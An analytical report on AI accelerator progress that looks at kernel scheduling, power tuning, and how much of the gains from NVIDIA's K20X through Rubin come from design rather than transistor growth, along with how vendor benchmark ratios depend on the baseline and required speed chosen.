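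A rough estimate puts DeepSeek-R1 inference on Blackwell Ultra at 5% of the chip's peak four-bit arithmetic rate. The model uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and each takes one multiplication and one addition. At the 9,821 tokens per second that Blackwell Ultra reaches in the MLPerf offline test, that is about 730 teraflops. The estimate leaves out prompt processing and the arithmetic between tokens in attention, so actual utilisation is higher. In principle, throughput could rise many times over, but kernel tuning cannot achieve most of that gain because decode has to keep reading weights and caches from memory.

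### On-device scheduling and links

The firmware that controls scheduling, links and power runs on accelerators, network adapters and switches. Firmware updates usually arrive with new drivers and libraries, and vendors rarely publish separate figures for the gains from firmware.

Normally, the server's CPU launches each kernel on the GPU. Suppose a decode pass consists of 1,000 kernels that take 8 milliseconds in total, with a gap of 2 microseconds after each. The gaps add 2 milliseconds, a fifth of the pass. If the kernels become twice as fast but the gaps stay the same, the pass takes 6 milliseconds and the gaps account for a third of it. Faster chips also increase the gaps' share. When NVIDIA removed points at which the CPU and GPU waited for each other in the object-detection model Mask R-CNN, the H100 became 25% to 30% faster in a 32-GPU run, while the older A100 barely changed.

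One remedy is to let the GPU start preparing the next kernel before the current one has finished. NVIDIA's software for this, Programmatic Dependent Launch, contributed to the 2.8-fold gain on Blackwell. Another is to record a sequence of kernels and hand it to the GPU, which runs it without further instructions from the CPU. NVIDIA provides this through CUDA Graphs, part of its CUDA programming platform.

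Mixture-of-experts models were difficult to record because the number of tokens sent to each expert changes with every batch. The CPU had to read those numbers back from the GPU before it could launch the next kernel with the right sizes. For the June 2026 MLPerf round, NVIDIA wrote kernels that read the sizes directly from GPU memory, where an earlier kernel has left them. It also set aside memory in advance, so the CPU no longer has to allocate it. With these changes, a whole training step can run without the CPU.

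This change and the associated kernel fusions made training over 8% faster for DeepSeek-V3 and 93% faster for the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B. The smaller model probably gained more because its kernels finish sooner, so launch gaps take up a larger share of its training time. Removing the CPU from the loop also prevents a delay on one server from holding up thousands of GPUs, a problem NVIDIA describes in clusters of more than 2,000 GPUs.

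Traffic between GPUs also needs scheduling. Training software relies on collective operations, in which a group of GPUs exchanges or adds up data. Inside a rack, these operations run over NVLink. Between racks, the traffic of a mixture-of-experts model comes in large bursts, and conventional Ethernet uses a fixed formula to assign each stream of data to one path. When two GPUs each send a full-speed stream and two equally fast paths are available, a formula that assigns paths as if at random puts both streams on the same path half the time. Each stream then takes twice as long, while the other path stays empty.

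NVIDIA's Spectrum-X network instead sends each packet along the least busy path, and the receiving adapter puts the packets back in order. When many senders target the GPU that holds a popular expert, a separate control system slows them before buffers overflow. NVIDIA does not publish a separate speedup for these methods. Going from 256 to 1,024 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, Megatron Core kept 98.5% of its speed per GPU on DeepSeek-V3, and TorchTitan and JAX kept 97%, so even perfect scaling would add only about 1.5% to Megatron Core's speed at 1,024 GPUs.

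### Clocks, voltage and power budgets

Firmware also sets the clock speed and voltage. The power that a chip spends on switching its transistors follows a simple rule:

dynamic power ∝ voltage² × frequency

Cutting voltage and frequency by 10% each lowers dynamic power by 27%, to 0.729 (0.9² × 0.9) of the original, and lowers peak speed by 10%. With a fixed supply of electricity, an operator could run 1.37 times as many chips at 90% of their speed, for 1.23 times the output.

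Real savings are smaller because some power does not depend on the clock. If 30% of a chip's power goes on leakage and other fixed loads, the same cut reduces total power by only 19%, and output for the same electricity rises 1.11-fold. Voltage also has a minimum, below which transistors no longer switch reliably. At that minimum, slowing the clock further saves power only in proportion to the speed lost. Workloads that wait on memory lose less speed when the clock slows. During decode the matrix units are often idle, so a slower core clock may hardly affect tokens per second as long as the memory keeps its speed.

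NVIDIA's software has preset profiles for training, inference, memory-bound and compute-bound work, so an operator does not have to tune clocks and power for every job. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* estimates that a 500-megawatt site could run up to 30% more GPUs on the same power at Max-Q, the setting with the highest performance per watt. The gain in tokens depends on how much each GPU slows down. With 30% more GPUs each running 10% slower, the site would produce 17% more tokens.

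A related gain comes from reserving power more tightly. Data centres traditionally set aside the maximum draw of every rack, even though racks seldom all reach it together. NVIDIA describes a control system, DSX MaxLPS, that measures the power each GPU and rack is using and lends unused allowance to others in the same group. If the group approaches its limit, the software tightens the limits again. In August 2026 NVIDIA published tests that combined this control with the tuned profiles:

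| | Blackwell rack | Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|
| Model served | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Power reserved per rack, before | 125 kW | 136 kW |
| Power reserved per rack, after | 90 kW | 101 kW |
| Extra racks in the same budget | 39% | 35% |
| Performance per watt | about 1.5× | 1.3–1.4× |

NVIDIA states that throughput was maintained at the lower settings. Rubin's gain in performance per watt is about what the smaller power reservation alone would give. Blackwell's is slightly larger, which implies roughly 8% more output per rack. The table compares the power that operators reserve, so the electricity that the racks consume may have fallen by less than a quarter. The reserved figure is the relevant one for a site whose grid connection is full, though its electricity bill depends more on consumption. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Factory Energy Efficiency Through Full-Stack Inference and Training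 Optimizations* puts power at up to 40% of an AI data centre's operating expenses.

Lambda tested the system on five racks of eight-GPU Blackwell servers. According to NVIDIA, Lambda ran 19 servers on the power budget of 16 and obtained 24% more tokens and 23% better performance per watt. Output per server rose by about 4%, so the tighter limits did not slow this workload. The gain is well below the 35% to 39% from NVIDIA's own rack tests, though the servers and probably the workloads differed. The software that shifts power between racks is still a developer preview. NVIDIA advises against production use outside authorised collaborations and suggests that operators begin with a pilot that runs four racks on the power budget of three.

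Power tuning affects output per transistor differently from faster kernels because part of its gain comes from adding GPUs. Lambda's 19% more GPUs contain 19% more transistors, so its 24% rise in tokens is a 4% rise in tokens per transistor. In the example of a site with 30% more GPUs, each running 10% slower, output per megawatt rises by 17% but output per transistor falls by 10%.

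## Separating design gains from transistor gains

The best-known breakdown of accelerator progress is a slide from Dally's 2023 talk. It runs from the K20X, a GPU that NVIDIA released in November 2012, to the H100. Over that decade, peak throughput rose 1,015-fold, from 3.94 to 4,000 trillion operations per second. Dally credited most of this gain to number formats, complex instructions and sparsity, and only a factor of 2.5 to better manufacturing processes. The specifications of the two chips suggest that accelerators depend on transistor scaling much more than a factor of 2.5 would imply.

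### Dally's breakdown and its update

The slide plots seven chips, and the operation it counts changes along the way:

| Chip | Released | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Gain over the previous chip | Operation counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | – | 32-bit |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 1.7× | 32-bit |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 3.1× | 16-bit |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 5.9× | 16-bit, matrix instructions |
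| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | 2.1× | 8-bit, matrix instructions |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8× | 8-bit, matrix instructions, sparse |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2× | 8-bit, matrix instructions, sparse |

The largest step, from the P100 to the V100, came with the first matrix instructions. Dally places both chips at 16 nm, so a new process node explains little of it. The last two rows count operations in sparse mode, which developers rarely used. Without sparsity, the H100's peak is 2,000 trillion operations per second and the gain over the decade is 508-fold.

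Dally extended the account in May 2026 in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The gain had grown to 5,000-fold over twelve years, ending with Blackwell:

| Source of gain | 2023 account | 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× (implied) |
| Process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
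| Two dies in one GPU | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

Dally gave no separate figure for instructions in 2026, but the other factors imply a gain of about 13-fold. He also said in the lecture that each halving of number length gives a four-fold saving, or "almost" four-fold from 8 to 4 bits. Three halvings would then give nearly 64-fold, but the stated 32-fold fits the chips' actual peak rates better, since those only double between 8 and 4 bits.

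Dally said the 5,000-fold gain was "really 2,500" because Blackwell consists of two dies. The gain also relies on sparsity, since 5,000 times the 4-teraflop baseline is 20 petaflops, twice Blackwell's dense four-bit peak. Without sparsity, the gain per die is about 1,270-fold, still a doubling roughly every 14 months.

### The transistors inside the design gains

In the 2026 lecture, Dally explained that the process factor measures performance per watt. The node labels shrank sevenfold, from 28 to 4 nm, but the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold, and efficiency rose about threefold. Performance per watt is a reasonable measure of what a node does for a chip limited by power, but it does not measure growth in transistor counts. A press report that StatNano (2023) republished nevertheless listed the 2.5-fold factor under the heading "Moore's Law".

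The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors (The Register, 2012), and the H100 has 80 billion, 11.3 times as many. Dally attributes most of the gain from complex instructions to the H100's matrix units, which are built from some of those extra transistors.

Comparing the two chips in one number format shows how much speed the extra silicon added without any change in the arithmetic. At 32 bits, Epoch AI lists 3.9 teraflops for the K20X and 67 for the H100, a 17-fold increase. The H100 has 6.3 times as many ordinary cores (16,896 against 2,688), and each runs at about 2.7 times the clock speed. The number of cores grew only about half as much as the number of transistors because the rest of the silicon went to other components, including matrix units.

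The thousandfold gain therefore splits in at least two ways:

- Dally's account: 2.5 (process) × 200 (formats and instructions) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000
- At fixed precision: 17 (32-bit speed) × 30 (8-bit matrix units instead of 32-bit cores) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,020

The 30-fold factor comes from the H100 alone, whose dense 8-bit peak is about 30 times its 32-bit peak. Both splits describe the same two chips, but the gain attributed to formats and instructions is nearly seven times as large in the first.

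Performance per watt supports the second split. The K20X drew 235 watts, according to TechPowerUp, and the H100 draws 700. At 32 bits, performance per watt rose 5.7-fold, more than twice Dally's process factor. Better design of the ordinary cores may explain some of that difference. Dally doesn't list the threefold rise in power as a separate factor, although his total measures the gain in speed rather than in speed per watt.

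The amount left to credit to design depends on what one removes first:

| What is removed | Its growth, K20X to H100 | Gain left, sparse peak | Gain left, dense peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process, as Dally measures it | 2.5× | 406× | 203× |
| Process and extra power | 7.5× | 135× | 68× |
| Transistor count | 11.3× | 90× | 45× |
| Speed at 32 bits | 17× | 60× | 30× |
| Transistor count and clock speed | about 30× | 34× | 17× |

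A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. Process in Dally's sense accounts for 1.3 of them, growth in transistor count for 3.5, and growth in transistor count and clock speed together for 4.9. The third row of the table shows that accelerators outpaced transistor counts by a factor of 45 on dense arithmetic, or 90 for a user who could exploit sparsity fully. The last row probably understates the gain from design, because a chip with 30 times the K20X's switching capacity could not have run at full speed within 700 watts.

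Starting the comparison at the K20X also makes the design gains look larger. It dates from before NVIDIA designed chips for AI, and The Register noted that every block of 192 cores had 64 units for 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks do not need.

By the same method, dense throughput rose about 2,540-fold from the K20X to Blackwell on 29 times as many transistors, or 87-fold per transistor. That is 1.9 times the H100's 45-fold gain. The move from 8 to 4 bits doubles peak throughput, which accounts for all of the improvement over the H100.

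### Why the order of credit matters

If a chip issues every 32-bit multiply-add as a separate instruction, the arithmetic takes 4.6 picojoules and the instruction overhead takes 30, on Dally's 45 nm figures. Switching to 8-bit numbers cuts the arithmetic to 0.3 picojoules, and adding an instruction that performs 512 multiply-adds at once cuts the overhead per operation to 0.06 picojoules.

| Design | Energy per multiply-add (picojoules) |
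|---|---|
| 32-bit, one per instruction | 34.6 |
| 8-bit, one per instruction | 30.3 |
| 32-bit, 512 per instruction | 4.66 |
| 8-bit, 512 per instruction | 0.36 |

Shorter number formats and wider instructions together reduce energy use about 96-fold. If designers shorten the numbers first, formats account for a factor of 1.14 and instructions for 84. If they widen the instructions first, instructions account for 7.4 and formats for 13. The geometric mean of the two orders is 3.9 for formats and 25 for instructions, but using it is only a convention. Energy measurements cannot show which order is right.

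Transistors and design interact in the same way, each making the other's gain larger. A matrix unit that performs thousands of multiplications per cycle needs silicon for thousands of multipliers, so the matrix instruction would have been less useful on a chip with 7 billion transistors. If 80 billion transistors had been arranged as ordinary cores, they would have used most of their power on instruction overhead. Crediting design with everything except efficiency per watt attributes all of this joint gain to design, whereas dividing by transistor count attributes part of it to scaling.

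### The accelerator wall

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University worked out a more systematic way to remove the contribution of transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, define the return from specialisation as follows:

return from specialisation = measured gain ÷ gain expected from the chip's physical resources

The physical part comes from a model fitted to the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model takes a chip's process node, area or transistor count, clock speed and power limit, and estimates how much faster it should be than a reference chip if both designs used their resources equally well. The power limit matters a great deal for large chips. An 800 mm² chip at 5 nm could in principle deliver about 1,000 times the throughput of a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm, but an 800-watt limit reduces this to about 300 times.

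For chips without a published transistor count, the model estimates one from area and node:

transistors (billions) = 4.99 × (area in mm² ÷ node in nm²)^0.877

The model fits loosely. For the K20X, a 561 mm² chip made at 28 nm, it gives 3.7 billion transistors, about half the true figure. Such errors partly cancel when the model is used to compare similar chips, but small differences in the return from specialisation mean little.

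Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the method to four kinds of chip:

| Application | Measured gain in performance | Return from specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on dedicated chips | 510× per unit of area | 1.7× |
| Video decoding on dedicated chips | up to 64× | below 1× for the fastest chips |
| Games on GPUs, 65 nm to 16 nm | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Neural network AlexNet on reprogrammable chips | about 24× | up to 6× |
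| Neural network VGG-16 on reprogrammable chips | about 9× | up to 6× |

The Bitcoin chips improved 510-fold, with better physical resources accounting for a factor of 307 and design for the remaining factor of about 1.7. Mining repeats one fixed calculation, so designers had few ways to improve the chips beyond fitting more copies of the circuit onto each one. Moving from an ordinary processor to the first dedicated chips had brought a roughly thousandfold gain, but miners could make that move only once. The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest one. Among GPUs, the first design on a new node usually made worse use of its transistors than the last design on the old node, and later designs on the new node recovered.

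Neural networks were the exception, because researchers were still finding better algorithms. One team, for example, used a mathematical transform to reduce the number of multiplications in small image filters. But even among neural network designs, the fastest gained from larger and newer chips rather than from better use of them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted that returns would level off as the field matured.

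Fuchs and Wentzlaff called the end point the accelerator wall. A problem can be mapped onto a fixed number of transistors in a finite number of ways, and each improvement can be made only once. When transistor counts stop growing, performance can rise only until designers have used up the remaining options. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected 5 nm to be the last node and projected further gains by then of 1.4- to 2.5-fold for graphics and 2.1- to 3.4-fold for neural networks on reprogrammable chips. In a later summary for SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer architecture group, they noted that the stable, highly parallel problems that suit accelerators best are also the ones where returns run out soonest.

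### GPUs since 2019

AI accelerators kept improving past the accelerator wall. From the V100 to Blackwell, dense peak throughput rose 80-fold, from 125 teraflops at 16 bits to 10 petaflops at 4 bits, on 9.9 times as many transistors. The gain per transistor was about 8-fold, more than Fuchs and Wentzlaff found in any mature field they studied. Their neural network estimate was never a forecast for GPUs, because it was based on four years of data from reprogrammable chips. The move to 4-bit arithmetic also changed the problem the chips were solving, whereas their argument that design options are finite applies to a fixed problem.

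Holding the format constant removes that change. The next table uses speeds from Epoch AI and Dally's slide, and transistor counts from *H100 white paper*, The Register and Wccftech. The last two columns show teraflops per billion transistors:

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | 32-bit teraflops | 16-bit matrix teraflops | 32-bit, per billion | 16-bit matrix, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
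| K20X | 7.1 | 3.9 | – | 0.55 | – |
| V100 | 21.1 | 16 | 125 | 0.76 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 54.2 | 19.5 | 310 | 0.36 | 5.7 |
| H100 | 80 | 67 | 990 | 0.84 | 12.4 |
| Blackwell | 208 | 90 | 2,500 | 0.43 | 12.0 |

Throughput per transistor in 16-bit matrix arithmetic doubled once in seven years, between the A100 and the H100. NVIDIA made each matrix unit about twice as wide and raised the clock from 1.41 to 1.78 GHz, while power rose from 400 to 700 watts. 16-bit throughput per transistor did not improve from the V100 to the A100 or from the H100 to Blackwell. Of the 8-fold gain per transistor from the V100 to Blackwell, a factor of 4 came from shorter numbers and a factor of 2 from everything else.

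Larger samples show the same long-run pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 AI accelerators and found that their 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years (range 2.1 to 2.6). A second sample of 1,948 GPUs of all kinds improved at about the same rate. For 64-bit speed, Prather's *KHARMA* (2024), a chapter on black hole simulation software, fitted growth by a factor of 2^0.49 per year between 2006 and 2023, or a doubling about every two years. Prather describes this as GPUs delivering the full benefit of their growing transistor counts.

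In Epoch AI's newer data, which run to 2025, performance in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic grew 36% a year, again doubling every 2.3 years. The announcement of Epoch AI's hardware database gave a lower rate of about 20% a year for raw operations per second, but did not state the number format. All of these rates are at or below the 41% a year needed to double every two years.

Speed at 32-bit precision has tracked transistor counts less closely since 2022. Epoch AI lists 62 to 90 teraflops for the versions of Blackwell, compared with 67 for the H100, although Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors. NVIDIA chose to use the added transistors for other purposes, so a flat 32-bit trend no longer shows how much performance more transistors could provide.

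Design can still improve on what GPUs do with a given number of transistors. *Defying Moore* models a 12 nm accelerator called Galileo that outperforms the 7 nm A100 and the 5 nm H100 on deep learning. It drops features that neural networks do not need, such as 64-bit units and very large register files, and sends data to each part of the chip before that part requests it. The result comes from a model that assumes training can run almost entirely in 16 bits. If it is right, GPUs of 2022 were still some way from the limit of what design can gain. But removing unneeded hardware is a one-time gain, as was the Bitcoin miners' move to dedicated chips.

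### Work delivered to users

NVIDIA's best reply is that nobody buys an accelerator for its 32-bit speed. In the 2026 lecture, Dally described tokens per dollar as the measure most people really worry about. Customers who get the same answers from 8-bit arithmetic get the full benefit of the shorter format, however analysts classify the gain. Some of the researchers behind the fixed-precision trends agree. One researcher who worked on *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an earlier study based on 32-bit speed, later wrote that this format was "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML". Epoch AI also warns that 32-bit figures are biased against AI chips. It found that the H100 runs about 7 times as fast in its 19-bit format as in 32-bit, 15 times as fast in 16-bit and 30 times as fast in 8-bit.

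The reply correctly explains why the fixed-precision trend understates progress in AI, but it also applies to Dally's own chart, which shows peak rates. Memory bandwidth rose 13.2-fold, from about 250 gigabytes per second on the K20X to 3,300 on the H100. Suppose both chips run a language model that fits in the K20X's 6 gigabytes, with 32-bit weights on the K20X and 8-bit weights on the H100. Decode for a single user is limited by reading the weights, so it speeds up by at most 13.2 × 4, or about 53-fold. Processing long prompts in large batches could come much closer to the 508-fold gain in dense arithmetic.

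On real workloads, speed per transistor fell from the V100 to the A100, then rose with the H100. The A100 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the V100, but it ran only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast in *Defying Moore*'s six MLPerf applications. Dally's slides show the H100, with 1.5 times as many transistors as the A100, training up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 did in its first MLPerf submission. Software accounts for part of that gain, because the A100 itself had become up to 2.5 times as fast since that submission. If both maxima come from the same test, the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as a well-tuned A100, or 1.8 times as fast per transistor.

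## One chip generation measured in several ways

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell's 208 billion. Published performance gains range from 2.2-fold to 30-fold, so the gain per transistor could be anywhere from 1.4-fold to about 20-fold. The figures differ because testers chose different baselines, models, response speeds and units.

"Blackwell" itself can mean two chips with the same number of transistors. GB200 is the 72-GPU rack of the original Blackwell, and GB300 is the rack of Blackwell Ultra. B200 and B300 are the matching GPUs in eight-GPU servers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists four-bit peaks of 720 petaflops for a GB200 rack and 1,080 for a GB300 rack. Philpot, in *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72*, gives the Rubin rack 3,600 petaflops (the sparse figure) and 2,500 (the dense one), so the peak rose by four different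 amounts:

| Rubin rack | Over GB200 | Over GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2,500 petaflops | 3.5× | 2.3× |
| Sparse, 3,600 petaflops | 5.0× | 3.3× |

On the dense figures, which allow a like-for-like comparison, Rubin's gain per transistor is 2.2-fold over GB200 and 1.4-fold over GB300. The gain over GB200 is larger because it includes Blackwell Ultra's 1.5-fold design gain.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

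Peak throughput is a poor guide to performance on workloads that wait for memory. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by memory and links as well as arithmetic. It estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), the index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

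By this index, one Rubin GPU has about 2.2 times the capacity of a Blackwell Ultra GPU, or 1.4 times the capacity per transistor. The gain per GPU is close to the 2.4-fold rise in memory bandwidth, as expected with such long caches.

The index is calculated from specifications and leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, the measured throughput of GB300 was about half the calculated figure. Epoch AI's May 2026 article suggests where such a shortfall arises. Epoch AI fitted a similar calculation to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time that GPUs spend exchanging data. These corrections cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000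 tokens per second.

If both generations fall short of their calculated throughput by the same percentage, the ratio between them doesn't change. But if GB300 reached 50% of its calculated throughput and Rubin, with newer software, reached 40%, the measured gain would be 1.8-fold instead of 2.2-fold, and the gain per transistor would be 1.1-fold. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an engineer's post from January, contains a similar guess of a 1.5- to 2-fold gain over GB300 for most workloads without special tuning.

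### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf entries are complete systems that vendors tune themselves. In the v6.1 round of 2026, Rubin's performance reached 2.5 times Blackwell's on the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7 times on Qwen3-VL, which processes images as well as text. Per transistor, the gains were 1.5-fold and 2.3-fold.

The difference between the two models may be partly due to the age of the tests. Qwen3-VL entered the suite in the previous round, v6.0, when MLCommons added or updated five of its eleven data-centre tests. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark tables, lists the results of that round. An eight-GPU B300 server scored 78 on Qwen3-VL, and a server with the older B200 scored 79. Four GPUs of a GB300 rack scored 61, or 1.6 times as much per GPU as the B300 server. Such large variation suggests that submitters had not finished tuning, so software alone could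 improve scores more in the next round.

According to the same page, GB300 has 1.28 times the per-GPU performance of GB200 on DeepSeek-R1, although GB300's peak four-bit performance is 1.5 times GB200's. A 2.5-fold gain over GB300 would therefore be a 3.2-fold gain over GB200.

### Benchmarks that replay coding agents

The largest published gains come from new benchmarks that imitate AI agents. An agent sends the model its whole history at every turn, so its prompts are long and mostly repeat earlier ones, and the system can fetch the repeated part from the key-value cache.

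SemiAnalysis released AgentX, part of its InferenceX suite (formerly InferenceMax), in August 2026. It replays 393 sessions that SemiAnalysis staff recorded with the coding agent Claude Code (Quilici, Shan, Ibarra et al., *AgentX*, 2026). The replay hides the content but keeps the pattern of repeated text and the timing of requests. In runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. With a cache hit rate of 95%, about the level SemiAnalysis reports, only 4,400 of those input tokens would need processing. The older InferenceX tests use a fixed 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, with no repeated text.

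Memory capacity matters far more in such a test than in a fixed-length one. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 0.8 terabytes when stored at four bits per weight. A B300 server has 2.3 terabytes of HBM and a B200 server has 1.5, which leaves about 1.5 terabytes for caches on the B300 server and 0.7 on the B200. The B300 server therefore has about twice as much room for caches with only about 50% more memory. Quilici and colleagues measured a similar difference, with caches for 43 million tokens on the B300 server and 22 million on the B200. With 384 sessions running, 91% of the B300 server's input was already in HBM. On the B200 server, the figure was 73% with only 196 sessions, and much of the rest had to be fetched from slower memory. Rubin doesn't have this advantage over Blackwell Ultra because both have the same memory capacity.

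Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts agents instead of tokens. Artificial Analysis sets a required speed and searches for the largest number of agents that a system can serve at that speed. It raises the load until the system misses the target, then narrows the range by repeated halving. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the required speeds are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second, and 95% of first tokens must arrive within 10, 5 and 3 seconds respectively. Session inputs average about 27,000 tokens, which is shorter than in AgentX.

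MLCommons has its own agent benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, whose first results came out in November 2026. It mixes coding sessions with business workflows. According to NVIDIA (2026), the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th. The benchmark compares the model's tool calls with reference answers, so a submitter cannot gain speed by degrading the model.

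### NVIDIA's per-megawatt figures

NVIDIA's general claim is that Rubin delivers up to 10 times Blackwell's agentic throughput per unit of energy. In July 2026, CoreWeave reported that a Rubin rack produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack on DeepSeek-R1, with both racks serving users at the same speed. For the same model and the same two racks, Ibarra and colleagues reported gains of 5.4-fold per megawatt and 5-fold per dollar. They noted that the gains would be larger if the GB200 rack ran its early 2025 software.

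The 30-fold figure dates from August. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. NVIDIA found the 30-fold gain at 160 tokens per second per user. It ran these tests itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them. The 30-fold and 35-fold figures probably come from different operating points, because together they would otherwise imply that a megawatt of Rubin racks costs less to own and run than a megawatt of GB300 racks. The gains that Ibarra and colleagues found imply that it costs about 8% more.

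In provisional MLPerf Endpoints results that NVIDIA published in November, Rubin delivered over 10 times GB300's throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens per second. Across three models, the gain was 5- to 10-fold.

### How the required speed sets the ratio

The 40-billion-parameter example from earlier, with 20 gigabytes of weights and a 5-gigabyte cache for each user, shows how a modest difference between chips can turn into a very large ratio. At a required speed, the GPU can read only so much data per token, which limits the number of users:

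users = (memory bandwidth ÷ required speed − 20 GB) ÷ 5 GB

Rubin's bandwidth is 19.2 TB/s and Blackwell Ultra's is 8 TB/s. Both can hold at most 53 users in memory.

| Required tokens per second for each user | Users on Rubin | Users on Blackwell Ultra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | 28 | 1.9× |
| 100 | 34 | 12 | 2.8× |
| 200 | 15 | 4 | 3.8× |
| 320 | 8 | 1 | 8× |
| 350 | 6 | 0 | no limit |

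Every row compares the same two chips. At 50 tokens per second, Rubin runs out of memory capacity before it runs out of bandwidth, so the ratio is below the 2.4-fold difference in bandwidth. At 320, Blackwell Ultra uses nearly all its bandwidth to read the weights for a single user, and at 350 it cannot serve anyone. A tester can get almost any ratio by picking a speed just below Blackwell Ultra's limit. Comparing speeds at an equal number of users avoids this problem, and in this example Rubin is then exactly 2.4 times as fast for any number of users.

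The baseline in NVIDIA's Kimi K3 comparison is close to such a limit. The GB300 system served 48 requests on 48 GPUs at 56 tokens per second each. The Rubin system served 1,024 requests on 32 GPUs, or 32 per GPU, at 50 tokens per second. One request per GPU is a very small batch, and GB300 might have produced far more at a slightly lower speed. When NVIDIA compared the two systems at equal numbers of requests, Rubin was 3 to 5 times as fast for each user across the same three models. This gain is large, but much smaller than the ratio of output at a fixed speed.

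The 30-fold figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro probably arises the same way. Memory bandwidth, peak throughput and link speed each rose less than 2.5-fold from GB300 to Rubin, so a 30-fold gap suggests that GB300 had very little capacity left at 160 tokens per second.

Testers also define speed in different ways. Standard interactivity counts only the time after the first token, while the end-to-end version includes the wait before it. If a system takes 2 seconds to produce its first token and then streams a 413-token reply at 160 tokens per second, the reply takes 4.6 seconds in total, and the end-to-end speed is 90 tokens per second. Agents send many short replies, so the wait makes up a large share of their total time. In the Kimi K3 comparison, which used end-to-end speed, one request in ten waited longer than 4.7 seconds for its first token on Rubin, and longer than 2.3 seconds on GB300.

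### Per megawatt and per GPU

Converting a gain per megawatt into a gain per GPU requires knowing how much power each GPU accounts for, and benchmarks count power differently. AgentX and MLPerf Endpoints use provisioned power, which includes the rest of the system. AA-AgentPerf counts the measured draw of the GPU and its memory, but not processors, networks or cooling. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for GB300 at the 20-token tier, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GPU. If both figures refer to the same tier, each GPU drew about 630 watts. An untuned Blackwell rack provisions about 1,740 watts per GPU, so the same system would score about a third as many agents per megawatt of provisioned power.

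On Kimi K3, Rubin's gain over GB300 is 11-fold per kilowatt but 28-fold per GPU. Rubin produced 41,414 tokens per second on 100.9 kilowatts, and GB300 produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts. NVIDIA lists 32 GPUs for Rubin and 48 for GB300, which implies 3.2 kilowatts per Rubin GPU and 1.25 per GB300 GPU, a surprisingly large difference.

The Rubin power figure almost equals the 101 kilowatts that NVIDIA reserves for an entire tuned rack of 72 GPUs. The Blackwell figure of 60 kilowatts is exactly two-thirds of the 90 kilowatts reserved for a tuned Blackwell rack, which matches the 48 of 72 GPUs in use. NVIDIA may have counted a full rack's power for the Rubin run while using less than half of the rack. If so, counting power only for the GPUs used would make the gain per kilowatt about 25-fold. If the Rubin run used all 72 GPUs, the gain per GPU would be about 12-fold.

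The untuned power reservations, 125 kilowatts for a Blackwell rack and 136 for a Rubin rack, allow a rough conversion of the other per-megawatt claims to gains per transistor. Each Rubin GPU accounts for about 1.09 times as much power as a Blackwell GPU, so the gain per transistor is about two-thirds of the gain per megawatt.

| Measure | Baseline | Published gain | Gain per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
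| Epoch AI's index | GB300 | 2.2× per GPU | 1.4× |
| Dense four-bit peak | GB300 | 2.3× per GPU | 1.4× |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1, DeepSeek-R1 | Blackwell | up to 2.5× | 1.5× |
| Dense four-bit peak | GB200 | 3.5× per GPU | 2.2× |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1, Qwen3-VL | Blackwell | up to 3.7× | 2.3× |
| Ibarra and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | GB200 | 5.4× per megawatt | about 3.6× |
| CoreWeave, DeepSeek-R1 | GB200 | 10× per megawatt | about 7× |
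| NVIDIA, Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second | GB300 | 11× per kilowatt | 8× to 17× |
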